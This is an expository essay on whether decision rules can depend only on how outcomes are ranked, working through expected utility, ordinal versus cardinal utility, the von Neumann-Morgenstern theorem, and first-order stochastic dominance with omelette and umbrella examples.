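# Expected utility maximisation and ordinal invariance: can a decision rule depend only on how outcomes are ranked?

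## What does it mean for a decision rule to respect only the ranking of outcomes?

In decision theory, a decision rule is a procedure for ranking options when the chooser does not know how each will turn out. The standard rule, expected utility maximisation, assigns a number called a utility to every possible outcome. It then averages the utilities for each option, weighted by their probabilities, and ranks the option with the highest average first. Economists have often used the rule to describe or predict what people do, and philosophers discuss it as an account of what people ought to do.

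People can often tell which of two outcomes they prefer without being able to tell by how much. If utilities record only that order, many other lists of numbers would record it equally well. A decision rule is *ordinally invariant* if replacing one such list with another never changes which options it selects. Expected utility maximisation is not ordinally invariant, because it compares averages, which depend on the sizes of the utilities. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied whether this counts against the rule and what a chooser could use instead, though they have not always meant the same thing by "ordinally invariant".

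### An omelette with six outcomes

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* derives expected utility from axioms about preference, used the example of a cook who has already broken five good eggs into an omelette. A sixth egg may be rotten, and the cook can break it into the omelette, break it into a cup to check it, or throw it away. In *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1997) ranked the six possible results from 6 (best) to 1 (worst) and expected their readers to agree with the order.

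| | Egg is fresh | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the omelette | six-egg omelette (6) | nothing to eat (1) |
| Break it into a cup | six-egg omelette, a cup to wash (5) | five-egg omelette, a cup to wash (3) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted (2) | five-egg omelette (4) |

The columns are *states*, the different ways the world may be, and the cook has no control over which one holds. The cells contain *outcomes*, the possible final results of the choice, described in as much detail as matters to the cook, so a six-egg omelette with a cup to wash and a six-egg omelette without one are separate outcomes. Each row is an *act*, which assigns an outcome to every state.

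Suppose the cook thinks the egg has a 0.7 chance of being fresh. Every act then produces a *lottery*, a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Breaking the egg into the omelette produces a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst. Unlike the act, the lottery does not specify which state leads to which outcome.

A *utility function* u gives each outcome a real number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, contemporary decision theorists usually take these numbers to measure preference, where the classical utilitarians took them to measure pleasure or happiness. The *expected utility* of an act a is the sum, over all states s, of the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome that the act yields there:

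EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a(s))

If the cook uses the ranks in the table as utilities, breaking the egg into the omelette scores 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5. Using the cup scores 4.4, and throwing the egg away scores 2.6.

We can also summarise a lottery without averaging utilities, by using its quantiles. The *cumulative distribution* F(t) is the probability of getting a utility of t or less. For breaking the egg into the omelette, F is zero below 1, jumps to 0.3 at 1, and stays there until it jumps to 1 at 6. The *quantile* at a fraction α is the lowest level t at which F(t) reaches α. The quantile at one half is the median, which is 6 for the omelette, 5 for the cup and 2 for throwing the egg away. The quantiles at one quarter are 1, 3 and 2, so a cook who ranked acts by the lower quartile would choose the cup.

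### What the numbers are allowed to mean

Part of a utility function is information about the cook, and part is just a choice of notation. Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, offers a general way to separate the two. It classifies scales by which transformations of their numbers leave them fit for their purpose. Mineral hardness is the usual example of an *ordinal* scale. Talc scores 1 and topaz 8 because topaz scratches talc, and any other increasing list of numbers would convey the same facts about scratching. Temperatures in degrees Celsius also let us compare one interval with another. Converting to Fahrenheit multiplies by a constant and adds another, which preserves those comparisons, whereas squaring the readings would destroy them.

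Utility theory has the same two cases:

- *Ordinal utility* carries only the ranking of outcomes. Any *order-preserving transformation*, meaning any strictly increasing function applied to the numbers, gives an equally good utility function.
- *Cardinal utility* also carries the ratios of differences between outcomes. Only *positive affine transformations* are allowed: multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

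Not having a cup to wash after a six-egg omelette raises the cook's utility from 5 to 6, a step of 1. Having a five-egg omelette and a cup to wash, instead of nothing to eat, raises it from 1 to 3, a step of 2. If the cook multiplies every utility by 10 and adds 3, the steps become 10 and 20, and their ratio is still one half. If the cook instead lowers only the utility of having nothing to eat, from 1 to 0, the ranking of the six outcomes stays the same but the ratio falls to one third. The utilities before and after this second change represent the same preferences on an ordinal scale but different preferences on a cardinal one. Expected utility also treats them differently, since the change lowers the omelette's score to 4.2, below the cup's 4.4.

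When the chooser knows the state, the distinction makes no practical difference. A cook who was sure the egg was fresh would break it into the omelette under any utilities that give better outcomes higher numbers. Economists working on consumer choice without risk found that they could do without cardinal numbers, following Vilfredo Pareto's work in the 1900s, and the terms "ordinal" and "cardinal" utility come from a 1934 paper by John Hicks and Roy Allen. Under risk, defenders of expected utility need cardinal utility, which they can justify with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates their result that if preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms, a utility function represents them and is unique up to positive affine transformations.

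Stevens had already noticed that the case at the median of a distribution remains there under every order-preserving transformation, while the case at the mean is guaranteed to remain at the mean only under linear ones. He did not want to ban averages of ordinal data, since they often led to fruitful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

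### Two strengths of ordinal invariance

The weaker version of the requirement keeps all outcomes on one scale. A rule has *ordinal invariance on a common scale* if replacing the utilities u with m(u), for any order-preserving transformation m, never changes how the rule ranks any two options. The economist Charles Manski works with this version in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1986). Because the same m applies to every outcome in every state, it preserves comparisons between outcomes in different states. For example, wasting a good egg, which can happen only if the egg is fresh, remains worse than eating five eggs and washing a cup, which can happen only if the egg is rotten.

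Ranking acts by their lower quartile passes this test. A transformation may turn the quartile values 1, 3 and 2 into 0, 50 and 49, but the same three outcomes are still at the quartile, in the same order. If a rule mentions a fixed level of utility, as in "maximise the chance of doing better than 3", the 3 must stand for an outcome, here the five-egg omelette with a cup to wash, and must change with that outcome's utility when the scale changes. Manski transforms the critical level along with the utilities for this reason.

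The stronger version does not allow comparisons of outcomes across states. A rule has *state-by-state ordinal invariance* if its choice between two acts depends only on which of them does better in each state. Fargier and Perny (1999), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, introduced this as an axiom called "Qualitative Independence". It applies to two pairs of acts, f and g, and f′ and g′. If f is better than, equal to or worse than g in exactly the states where f′ is, respectively, better than, equal to or worse than g′, then the chooser must rank f against g in the same way as f′ against g′. Neither the particular outcomes nor comparisons with a third act make any difference. Dubois, Fargier and Perny (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*, called essentially the same condition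 "an axiom of ordinal invariance". The phrase therefore has two meanings in the literature, and a result about one need not hold for the other.

Any rule that satisfies the state-by-state condition also satisfies the common-scale one, because applying an increasing function to all utilities never changes which act does better in a state. The converse fails, as the omelette example shows. Using the cup does better than throwing the egg away if the egg is fresh (5 against 2) and worse if it is rotten (3 against 4). Breaking the egg into the omelette also does better than throwing it away if the egg is fresh (6 against 2) and worse if it is rotten (1 against 4). Under state-by-state invariance, the cook must therefore treat the two comparisons alike, so a cook who prefers the cup to throwing the egg away must also prefer breaking it into the omelette to throwing it away.

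The lower quartile does not treat them alike. It puts the cup above throwing the egg away (3 against 2) and throwing the egg away above the omelette (2 against 1). This order seems sensible for a cautious cook, since a rotten egg means some washing-up if it was broken into the cup but ruins the whole meal if it was broken into the omelette. This reasoning uses only the ranking of the six outcomes, but it does compare outcomes in different columns of the table.

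The gap also shows when the cook rescales each column separately. If the cook adds 100 to every utility in the rotten column, making them 101, 103 and 104, and leaves the fresh column as it was, the acts are still ranked the same way within each state. A rule with state-by-state invariance must therefore give the same overall ranking as before. But the lower quartiles are now 6 for the omelette, 5 for the cup and 2 for throwing the egg away, so the omelette has moved from last place to first. Invariance on a common scale doesn't require the quartile rule to keep its ranking here, because no single increasing function turns 1 into 101 and leaves 6 at 6.

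### Who asked, and why

Manski, who came to the problem from economics, wrote that expected utility had dominated applied research on rational behaviour under uncertainty since the early 1950s. Some theorists thought its axioms so compelling that any other behaviour was irrational, while others wanted to modify the theory in particular respects. Manski took a more permissive view, on which any pattern of choice is rational if it fits some preference ordering over probability distributions. This let him ask whether any interesting models of rational choice make predictions that stay the same under order-preserving transformations of utility. He proposed one model in which the agent maximises a quantile of utility and another in which the agent maximises the probability that utility exceeds a critical level.

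Manski wanted to show that ordinal utility is compatible with rational behaviour under uncertainty, contrary to what he called the conventional wisdom. He had found the atmosphere around expected utility "highly charged", and he put a list of disclaimers near the front of the working paper, which appeared in the journal *Theory and Decision* as Manski (1988). He did not think his ordinal models were superior to expected utility. He had not designed them to explain known violations of it, and he offered no axioms from which they would follow.

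In artificial intelligence the motive was more practical. Savage's theory starts from a person's preferences over acts and derives probabilities and utilities from them. In their 1997 paper, Dubois and colleagues posed the converse problem of how to construct a ranking of acts, by purely symbolic means, from a ranking of events by likelihood and a ranking of outcomes by preference. They considered this realistic because people cannot always express their uncertainty as a probability distribution or put numbers on their preferences. Their approach goes further than Manski's, which keeps the probabilities. The cook would no longer say 0.7, only that the egg is more likely to be fresh than rotten. Fargier and Perny gave a similar reason for their axiom, which is that in applications one cannot always elicit the information a numerical model requires.

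Ji Han's short note, *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty*, brings the two fields together. Han had no access to journal databases at the time and cites no earlier work. Han observes that models in game theory and artificial intelligence often maximise expected utility, which does not respect ordinal invariance, although economists widely regard ordinal utility as more desirable. Han means invariance on a common scale, and asks whether a decision maker can preserve it and still choose rationally. Han considers comparing whole cumulative distributions, taking a vote over the quantiles at which one option beats the other, ranking by the median or another quantile, and choosing by a threshold. With a threshold, an optimist looks at the chance of ending above it and a pessimist at the risk of ending below it.

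## Why does expected utility fail the test, and is that a fault?

Expected utility fails even the weaker test, invariance on a common scale, and three outcomes are enough to show it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. The walker's possible outcomes, from best to worst, are staying dry with free hands, staying dry while carrying the umbrella, and getting wet. If the chance of rain is one half, taking the umbrella guarantees the middle outcome, and leaving it at home is an even gamble between the best and the worst.

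Suppose the utilities are 0 for getting wet, 0.6 for staying dry with the umbrella and 1 for staying dry without it. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 and leaving it has 0.5, so maximising expected utility means taking it. Cubing the utilities is an order-preserving transformation, so the new values of 0, 0.216 and 1 rank the outcomes as before. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.216 while leaving it still has 0.5, so the choice reverses.

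Whether the choice reverses depends on the chance of a dry day, p. Leaving the umbrella scores p on both scales, since cubing does not change 0 or 1. The two scales lead to the same choice when p is below 0.216 or above 0.6, and to opposite choices in between. The Encyclopedia's numbers also produce a reversal when the chance of a dry day is 0.4. Utilities of 0, 5 and 10 then favour taking the umbrella (5 against 4), while utilities of 2, 4 and 8 favour leaving it (4.4 against 4). The choice reverses because the middle outcome is halfway up the first scale and a third of the way up the second, and 0.4 lies between those two fractions.

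### From Jensen's inequality to a changed choice

Han has a one-line argument that covers many transformations at once. It uses Jensen's inequality, which concerns strictly convex functions, those whose graphs bend upwards. If O is such a function and X is an uncertain quantity with mean E[X], then

E[O(X)] > O(E[X])

For the even gamble between 0 and 1, the mean of the cubes is 0.5 and the cube of the mean is only 0.125.

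Han's proof ends with this inequality, which does not yet show that any choice changes, because both sides concern the same gamble. To show a change, we can compare the gamble with a sure outcome whose utility c is slightly higher than E[X]. Before the transformation, expected utility ranks the sure outcome higher. Afterwards, the sure outcome scores O(c), which is less than E[O(X)] if c is close enough to E[X], so the gamble ranks higher. For the even gamble and cubing, the ranking reverses for any c between 0.5 and about 0.79 (the cube root of one half), which includes the umbrella's 0.6. If no sure outcome has a utility in the required range, we can adjust the gamble's probabilities until one does, provided there are at least three outcomes at different levels.

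Strictly concave functions, whose graphs bend downwards, cause reversals in the other direction, from the gamble to the sure outcome. But many order-preserving transformations are neither convex nor concave, and Han's argument does not cover them.

### Which transformations never change a choice

A positive affine transformation of utility turns each expected utility EU into a·EU + c, with a above zero, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, proves that no other transformation preserves the ranking of all lotteries. The proof uses three outcomes and a gamble that gives the best one with probability p and the worst one otherwise. We can call p the *indifference probability* when the gamble is exactly as good as getting the middle outcome for sure.

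Suppose that expected utility ranks all lotteries the same way whether we use the utility function u or the utility function v. Choose two outcomes b and w with u(b) > u(w). (If there are none, u is constant, v must be constant too, and they differ only by an added number.) Getting an outcome for sure is itself a lottery, so v(b) > v(w) as well. Now take any outcome z that lies between b and w. There is exactly one probability λ for which

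u(z) = λ·u(b) + (1 − λ)·u(w)

With u, then, z is exactly as good as a gamble with a λ chance of b and w otherwise. The same must hold with v, so

v(z) = λ·v(b) + (1 − λ)·v(w)

Solving the equation for u gives λ = [u(z) − u(w)] / [u(b) − u(w)]. Putting this into the equation for v gives

v(z) = v(w) + k·[u(z) − u(w)], where k = [v(b) − v(w)] / [u(b) − u(w)]

The number k is positive and does not depend on z, so v is k times u plus a constant. The argument also works if z is better than b or worse than w, because one of the three outcomes always lies between the other two and has its own indifference probability.

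In the umbrella example, cubing the utilities lowered the indifference probability from 0.6 to 0.216. An indifference probability also changed in the example of the cook with the doubtful egg. When the utility of having nothing to eat fell from 1 to 0, the indifference probability of a five-egg omelette with a cup to wash, measured against the best and worst outcomes, rose from 0.4 to 0.5.

The proof assumes that the chooser could face any gamble. Fishburn notes that if the set of lotteries is more limited, other transformations may also leave choices unchanged. For example, a walker in a desert town where the chance of a dry day never drops below 0.7 would leave the umbrella at home every day on either scale.

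### What changes when the scale bends

Suppose Ana has utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 for the three outcomes and Ben has 0, 0.216 and 1. They rank the outcomes the same way, but Ben will leave the umbrella at home when the chance of a dry day exceeds 0.216, while Ana will do so only when it exceeds 0.6.

Ana is the more risk-averse of the two, in a sense that the economist Menahem Yaari defined in 1969. Whenever she likes a lottery at least as much as some sure outcome, so does Ben, and whenever she strictly prefers the lottery, so does he. A theorem that John Pratt published in 1964 links this comparison to the shape of the transformation. Economists almost always apply it to amounts of money, but Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, point out that it holds whatever the outcomes are. For a finite set of outcomes and two utility functions u and v,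 these conditions are equivalent:

- A chooser with utilities v is more risk-averse than a chooser with utilities u. (This includes the case where they are equally so.)
- There is a strictly increasing, concave function φ such that v = φ(u).
- The functions u and v rank the outcomes identically, and for any outcomes x, y and z in ascending order, [v(z) − v(y)] / [v(y) − v(x)] is no greater than [u(z) − u(y)] / [u(y) − u(x)].

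Ana's utilities are the cube roots of Ben's, and the cube root is concave on this range. The gain in utility from the middle outcome to the best is two thirds of the gain from the worst to the middle for Ana, but more than three and a half times that gain for Ben. Only a cardinal scale preserves these ratios of utility differences.

A transformation can also make someone more cautious about some gambles and less cautious about others. Curello and colleagues mention cubing, which is neither concave nor convex over the whole real line. Cubing turns utilities of −1, −0.6 and 0 into −1, −0.216 and 0, which raises the indifference probability of the middle outcome from 0.4 to 0.784. Cubing lowers this probability when the utilities are above zero, as Ana and Ben show.

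When outcomes are amounts of money, we can also call a person risk-averse without comparing them to anyone else. Fishburn gives the example of someone who prefers a sure $4,000 to a 70% chance of $6,000, even though the gamble pays $4,200 on average. That person's *certainty equivalent* for the gamble, the sure amount they rank equal to it, is below $4,000. Getting wet and staying dry have no average, so in the umbrella case we can only say that one person is more cautious than another.

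### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

If Ana's and Ben's numbers were two descriptions of one person, it would be hard to defend a rule that gave them different advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the point as a dilemma. Either there is some substantive difference between the preferences that the two utility functions describe, or expected utility theory is "fickle". John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem offers a way out, because it starts from preferences between lotteries. Their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* announced the result, and the second edition of 1947 added a proof. Fishburn works with a tidier version of the axioms from 1967, which apply to any lotteries p, q and r:

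- *Order.* The chooser can compare any two lotteries, possibly finding them equally good, and the comparisons are transitive.
- *Independence.* If p is better than q, then for any probability λ strictly between 0 and 1, a λ chance of p with r otherwise is better than a λ chance of q with r otherwise.
- *Continuity.* If p is better than q and q is better than r, then some gamble between p and r is better than q, and some other gamble between p and r is worse than q.

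The usual argument for independence uses a two-stage draw. With probability 1 − λ, the chooser gets r whatever they picked. Their choice matters only in the other case, where it is between p and q. Fishburn finds continuity less compelling, describing it as more "a concession to our system of real numbers" than an intuitive requirement of rationality.

According to the theorem, a chooser's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the chooser does. The function is unique up to positive affine transformations, for the reason given above.

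For a finite list of outcomes, we can build the utility function directly. We give the best outcome a utility of 1, the worst a utility of 0, and every other outcome a utility equal to its indifference probability. Suppose Ana faces a lottery with a quarter chance of the best outcome, a half chance of the middle one and a quarter chance of the worst. She is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the best and a 0.4 chance of the worst, so independence lets us replace the middle outcome with that gamble. The lottery then has only the best and worst outcomes, with a 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55 chance of the best. We can reduce every lottery this way, and the resulting chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility, so Ana prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

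### The defence: the numbers describe a ranking of lotteries

In this construction, Ana says only which of two lotteries she prefers, or that she is indifferent between them. She never says how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. Her utility of 0.6 records one of her answers, and replacing it with 0.216 would record an answer she did not give. On this view the reversal is harmless, because the cubed utilities correctly describe Ben, who unsurprisingly makes a different choice.

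Economists took a while to see this. According to HET Website's *The Early Debates*, Paul Samuelson and William Baumol were among the early commentators who condemned expected utility for bringing back the cardinal utility that Pareto's followers had got rid of. Fishburn partly blames the word "utility", which economists had long used for a measure of psychic satisfaction. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, credit Daniel Ellsberg with being the first to clarify the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern used the word. His 1954 article separated their index, which concerns choices between risky options, from the index that economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall had used for riskless ones. In the same article, though, he expressed doubts about the consistency that the axioms demand.

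Baumol had changed his mind by 1958, when he published "The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal". A post on Econlib quotes his promise to show that the von Neumann-Morgenstern index "turns out to be just an ordinal measure" as neoclassical economists understood the term. Utility can be both cardinal and ordinal because the effect of a transformation depends on whether we apply it before or after averaging. Ana's expected utilities are 0.6 for taking the umbrella and 0.5 for leaving it. If we square these, they become 0.36 and 0.25, and taking the umbrella still wins. Cubing caused trouble because we did it before averaging. According to the HET Website, the utility of a lottery is ordinal, since any increasing function of it ranks the lotteries equally well, while the utilities of the outcomes inside the average are cardinal.

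The defence implies that these utilities need not measure how much better one outcome is than another. Fishburn describes someone who feels that $100 is better than $40 by as much as $40 is better than $0, so $40 is halfway between $0 and $100 on a scale of strength of preference. The halfway point on the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale is the sure amount this person ranks equal to an even gamble between $0 and $100. That amount could be $30 without violating the axioms. Ratios of differences are meaningful on both scales, but they mean different things. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, regards it as a strength of the later rank-dependent models that they clearly separate the diminishing value of extra wealth from attitudes to the probabilities of good and bad outcomes.

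### The reply: often only the outcomes have a ranking

The defence works only if there is a ranking of lotteries for the numbers to represent. Sometimes there is no such ranking, or nobody has elicited it. Suppose a friend knows only that the walker would most like to be dry with free hands and least like to be wet. Both Ana's and Ben's utilities fit this information. If the friend writes down 0.6 for the middle outcome and recommends the umbrella, the recommendation comes from the friend's choice of number. A different number would have described a different person, but that doesn't justify the choice, because the friend doesn't know which person the walker is.

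A defender of expected utility can reply that the rule needs little information beyond the ranking. With n outcomes at different levels, n − 2 indifference probabilities are enough to rank every lottery, so the cook with the doubtful egg would have to answer only four questions. I think this is a good reply for large problems, where a few judgments about simple gambles can settle many complicated ones.

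The theorem helps less in the umbrella case. When the chance of rain is one half, we only need to know whether the walker's indifference probability is above or below one half, which is the same question as whether to take the umbrella. The theorem can't help a walker who is undecided, because it takes preferences between lotteries as its input.

It is also possible for someone to have firm preferences between lotteries that no utilities can record. Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953, and HET Website gives a version with small prizes. Many people prefer a sure $100 to a lottery with a 10% chance of $500, an 89% chance of $100 and a 1% chance of nothing. For expected utility to agree, we need

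0.11·u($100) > 0.10·u($500) + 0.01·u($0)

The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $500 to an 11% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise in both cases. Expected utility agrees with that preference only if the inequality is reversed. Together, these preferences violate independence, so no assignment of utilities fits them, and the claim that utilities merely encode a ranking of lotteries does not apply.

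Failing the test therefore doesn't make expected utility inconsistent. If Ana's and Ben's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms, a rule that used only their shared ranking of outcomes would have to treat them alike, although they want different things. The complaint is justified when someone applies expected utility without information about the chooser's preferences between lotteries and picks the utilities themselves.

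### Expected utility as the chance of beating a benchmark

There is a way to write expected utility that makes no mention of cardinal utility. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, begin by scaling the utilities to run from 0 to 1. A utility function U of this kind climbs from 0 to 1 as outcomes improve, just as a cumulative distribution does. We can therefore treat U(x) as the probability that some random outcome V, the *benchmark*, is no better than x. If V is statistically independent of the lottery X, averaging these probabilities over the results of X gives

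E[U(X)] = Pr(X is at least as good as V)

Maximising expected utility is then the same as maximising the chance of matching or beating the benchmark. For Ana and Ben the calculation looks like this:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the benchmark is "dry with umbrella" | 0.6 | 0.216 |
| Chance that the benchmark is "dry with free hands" | 0.4 | 0.784 |
| Chance that taking the umbrella matches or beats it | 0.6 | 0.216 |
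| Chance that leaving the umbrella matches or beats it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ben's benchmark is harder to reach, and staying dry with an umbrella usually falls short of it, so he gambles. More generally, Castagnoli and Li Calzi attribute risk aversion over money to a pessimistic benchmark. A concave U puts more of the benchmark's probability on low amounts, so a modest but safe payment is likely to beat it.

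Written this way, the rule is unchanged by any order-preserving transformation, as long as we apply the transformation to the benchmark as well as the lottery. Ana's chance of success with the umbrella is 0.6 whether we label the three outcomes 0, 0.6 and 1, or 0, 0.216 and 1, or 1, 2 and 1,000, because only their order determines whether the lottery's result is at least as good as the benchmark. The original reversal occurred because we swapped Ana's benchmark for Ben's when we cubed her utilities and averaged the results.

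The cardinal information is now in the benchmark's probabilities. If y is better than x, the difference U(y) − U(x) is the chance that the benchmark is better than x but no better than y. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call the result "a cardinal measure of an ordinal assessment", because each comparison with the benchmark is ordinal but the probability of meeting the benchmark is a number on a fixed scale.

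It is less clear what the benchmark represents. Castagnoli and LiCalzi suggest that it could be the uncertain value of walking away from the decision, a target that the chooser does not know exactly, or a standard of what someone in the chooser's position can fairly expect. They admit that none of these fully convinces them, though they find all three more illuminating than the usual intuitions about cardinal utility. In a later paper (2006), they characterise standard expected utility as the case in which the benchmark is independent of the acts. If the benchmark varies with the option under consideration, the rule need not be expected utility.

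The friend who knows only how the walker ranks the outcomes can't use the new formula any more easily than the old one. The chance that Ana's benchmark is no better than staying dry with an umbrella is 0.6, the same as her indifference probability, and the friend can't work it out from the ranking. The ranking is enough if the benchmark is certain to be one particular outcome. The chooser then only has to name that outcome and maximise the chance of doing at least as well, which is close to Manski's rule with a critical level.

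## What can be decided from the ranking alone?

The friend who knows only how the walker ranks the three outcomes can't say whether to take the umbrella, but the ranking does settle some other choices. Suppose the walker keeps the umbrella by the door and decides whether to take it after a look at the sky. The walk can then end in any of the three outcomes, with chances that depend on the time of day. (In the evening it is too windy for an umbrella.)

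| Time of walk | Wet | Dry with umbrella | Dry with free hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Afternoon | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Evening | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

The friend can safely recommend the morning over the afternoon. In the morning the walker is more likely to stay dry (0.8 against 0.7) and to stay dry with free hands (0.5 against 0.3).

Economists call this relation *first-order stochastic dominance*. A lottery X dominates a lottery Y if, for every level of outcome, X gives at least as high a chance as Y of reaching that level or a better one. The dominance is strict if the chance is higher for at least one level. In terms of cumulative distributions, X dominates Y when

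F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) for every level t

The lower curve is the better one, because F(t) is the chance of doing no better than t. We can also state the condition with quantiles. If Q(α) is the quantile at the fraction α, then X dominates Y when

Q_X(α) ≥ Q_Y(α) for every α between 0 and 1

The two conditions are equivalent because Q(α) ≤ t exactly when F(t) ≥ α. One curve is therefore never above another if and only if it never reaches any height α at a smaller t than the other does.

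Dominance is ordinally invariant on a common scale. Han pictures an order-preserving transformation as stretching or squeezing the curves horizontally. Both curves change in the same way, so the lower one stays lower.

Researchers used stochastic dominance in various forms as early as 1932 but developed it widely only from 1969–1970, according to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*. *Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance* (Chambers, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites Quirk and Saposnik's *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions* (1962) and Hadar and Russell's *Rules for Ordering Uncertain Prospects* (1969) as early sources for the idea.

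### What every expected utility maximiser agrees on

The main theorem about dominance connects it with expected utility. X has at least as high an expected utility as Y under every increasing utility function if and only if X dominates Y. (With infinitely many outcomes, we consider only utility functions for which both expectations exist.)

To prove that agreement among all utility functions requires dominance, suppose X does not dominate Y. Then Y is more likely than X to reach some level t. Let v be the function that gives 1 to every outcome at level t or better and 0 to every other outcome. The average of v is the chance of reaching t, so Y has the higher average. Because v gives the same number to outcomes at different levels, it doesn't represent the full ranking, but we can add a small positive multiple of any bounded utility function that does. If the multiple is small enough, Y still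 has the higher average.

For the other direction, we can draw a single number α uniformly between 0 and 1 and use it for both lotteries, so that X gives its quantile Q_X(α) and Y gives its quantile Q_Y(α). Each lottery keeps its original probabilities, because Q(α) is at or below t exactly when α is at or below F(t), which has probability F(t). If X dominates Y, then X's result is at least as good as Y's for every α, so its utility is at least as high on every draw and therefore on average. The course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a version of this argument for wealth, in which a payment scheme replaces each result of the worse lottery with the result at the same quantile of the better one.

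In the walker's case, the morning and the afternoon differ only for two ranges of α. When α is between 0.2 and 0.3, the morning quantile is staying dry with the umbrella and the afternoon quantile is getting wet. When α is between 0.5 and 0.7, the morning quantile is free hands and the afternoon quantile is the umbrella. If the worst outcome has utility 0, the best has 1 and the middle one has m, the morning's lead in expected utility is

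0.1 × m + 0.2 × (1 − m)

This is positive for every m between 0 and 1. The morning's lead is 0.14 for Ana (m = 0.6) and about 0.18 for Ben (m = 0.216).

The ranking alone doesn't determine whether to walk in the morning or the evening. The walker is more likely to stay dry in the morning (0.8 against 0.6) but more likely to have free hands in the evening (0.6 against 0.5), so the two cumulative distributions cross. The morning has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.3m and the evening has 0.6, so the morning is better only if m is above one third. Ana should therefore go in the morning, because her m is above one third, and Ben should go in the evening, because his is below it.

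Whenever neither lottery dominates the other, the theorem guarantees that two utility functions rank the outcomes identically but disagree about the lotteries. No test based on the ranking alone can then give a verdict shared by every utility function with that ranking. This requires at least three outcomes. As *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable* (2019) points out, any two lotteries over the same two outcomes are comparable, since the one with the higher chance of the better outcome dominates.

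Even when two distributions cross, the crossing can be slight. *Some Indices to Measure Departures from Stochastic Order* (del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán, 2018) studies three measures of how far a pair of distributions departs from dominance. One of them compares the distributions quantile by quantile. The evening is better than the morning only when α is between 0.4 and 0.5, a tenth of the range, while the morning is better over a fifth of it. Order-preserving transformations leave these fractions unchanged, but using them to recommend a choice requires a further argument.

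### Dominance without doing better in every state

A dominant option can do worse than its rival in some states. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives the example of two tickets for one toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. If the coin lands heads, the Heads ticket pays more. But the Tails ticket dominates, because both tickets give a one-half chance of winning at least $1 and only the Tails ticket can pay $2.

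Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The Tails ticket strictly stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, but this verdict relies on comparing $2 on tails with $1 on heads, a comparison that a rule with state-by-state ordinal invariance cannot use. If the Tails prize is cut to 50 cents, the Heads ticket dominates instead. Each ticket still wins in the same state as before, so the rule must rank the tickets the same way in both cases. It therefore cannot prefer the dominant ticket both times.

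Tarsney gives a reason to care about dominance even though the dominated ticket might turn out better. When states are equally likely, we can rearrange which outcomes go with which states, without changing the outcomes' probabilities, so that the dominant option is at least as good in every state. In the coin example, the Tails ticket would pay its $2 on heads instead. Anyone who thinks that only outcomes and their probabilities matter should regard the rearranged ticket as equivalent to the original. Someone who prefers winning on heads for its own sake could object, but then "winning on heads" and "winning on tails" are different outcomes and should be ranked separately.

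*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) counts the requirement to avoid strictly dominated options among the most widely accepted principles in normative decision theory. It notes that rank-dependent and risk-weighted theories, which are more permissive about risk than expected utility, also satisfy it. Tarsney reports that the original version of prospect theory, a descriptive theory, allowed violations, and that this was largely why a newer version without them replaced it. The challenges to the requirement that he lists concern gambles without finite expectations and outcomes that the chooser can't compare with each other, neither of which arises for the walker.

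### How often is dominance silent?

Han expects that one option will rarely dominate another in real life, but gives no estimate. We can calculate one for a simple model. Suppose two lotteries each have n equally likely outcomes, all drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties. The chance that one lottery dominates the other is then 2/(n + 1).

We can derive this by sorting each lottery's outcomes from worst to best. X dominates Y if its worst outcome beats Y's worst, its second worst beats Y's second worst, and so on. We then merge the outcomes into one list in the same order and record only which lottery each came from. With n = 3, one possible pattern is Y X Y Y X X. There are C(2n, n) patterns, the number of ways to choose n of the 2n places for X, and all are equally likely. *Enumeration of k-Exceedance Lattice Paths* (2012) represents such patterns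 as paths on a grid, with a step east for each X and a step north for each Y.

X dominates Y exactly when, reading from the worst outcome upwards, we have never met more Xs than Ys. It is easier to count the patterns that break this condition:

1. Take a pattern that breaks it, and find the first place where the Xs are one ahead.
2. Swap X and Y in everything up to and including that place. The new pattern has n + 1 Ys and n − 1 Xs.
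3. Every pattern with n + 1 Ys and n − 1 Xs comes from exactly one of the original patterns. The Ys must go one ahead at some point, and swapping everything up to the first such place recovers the original.

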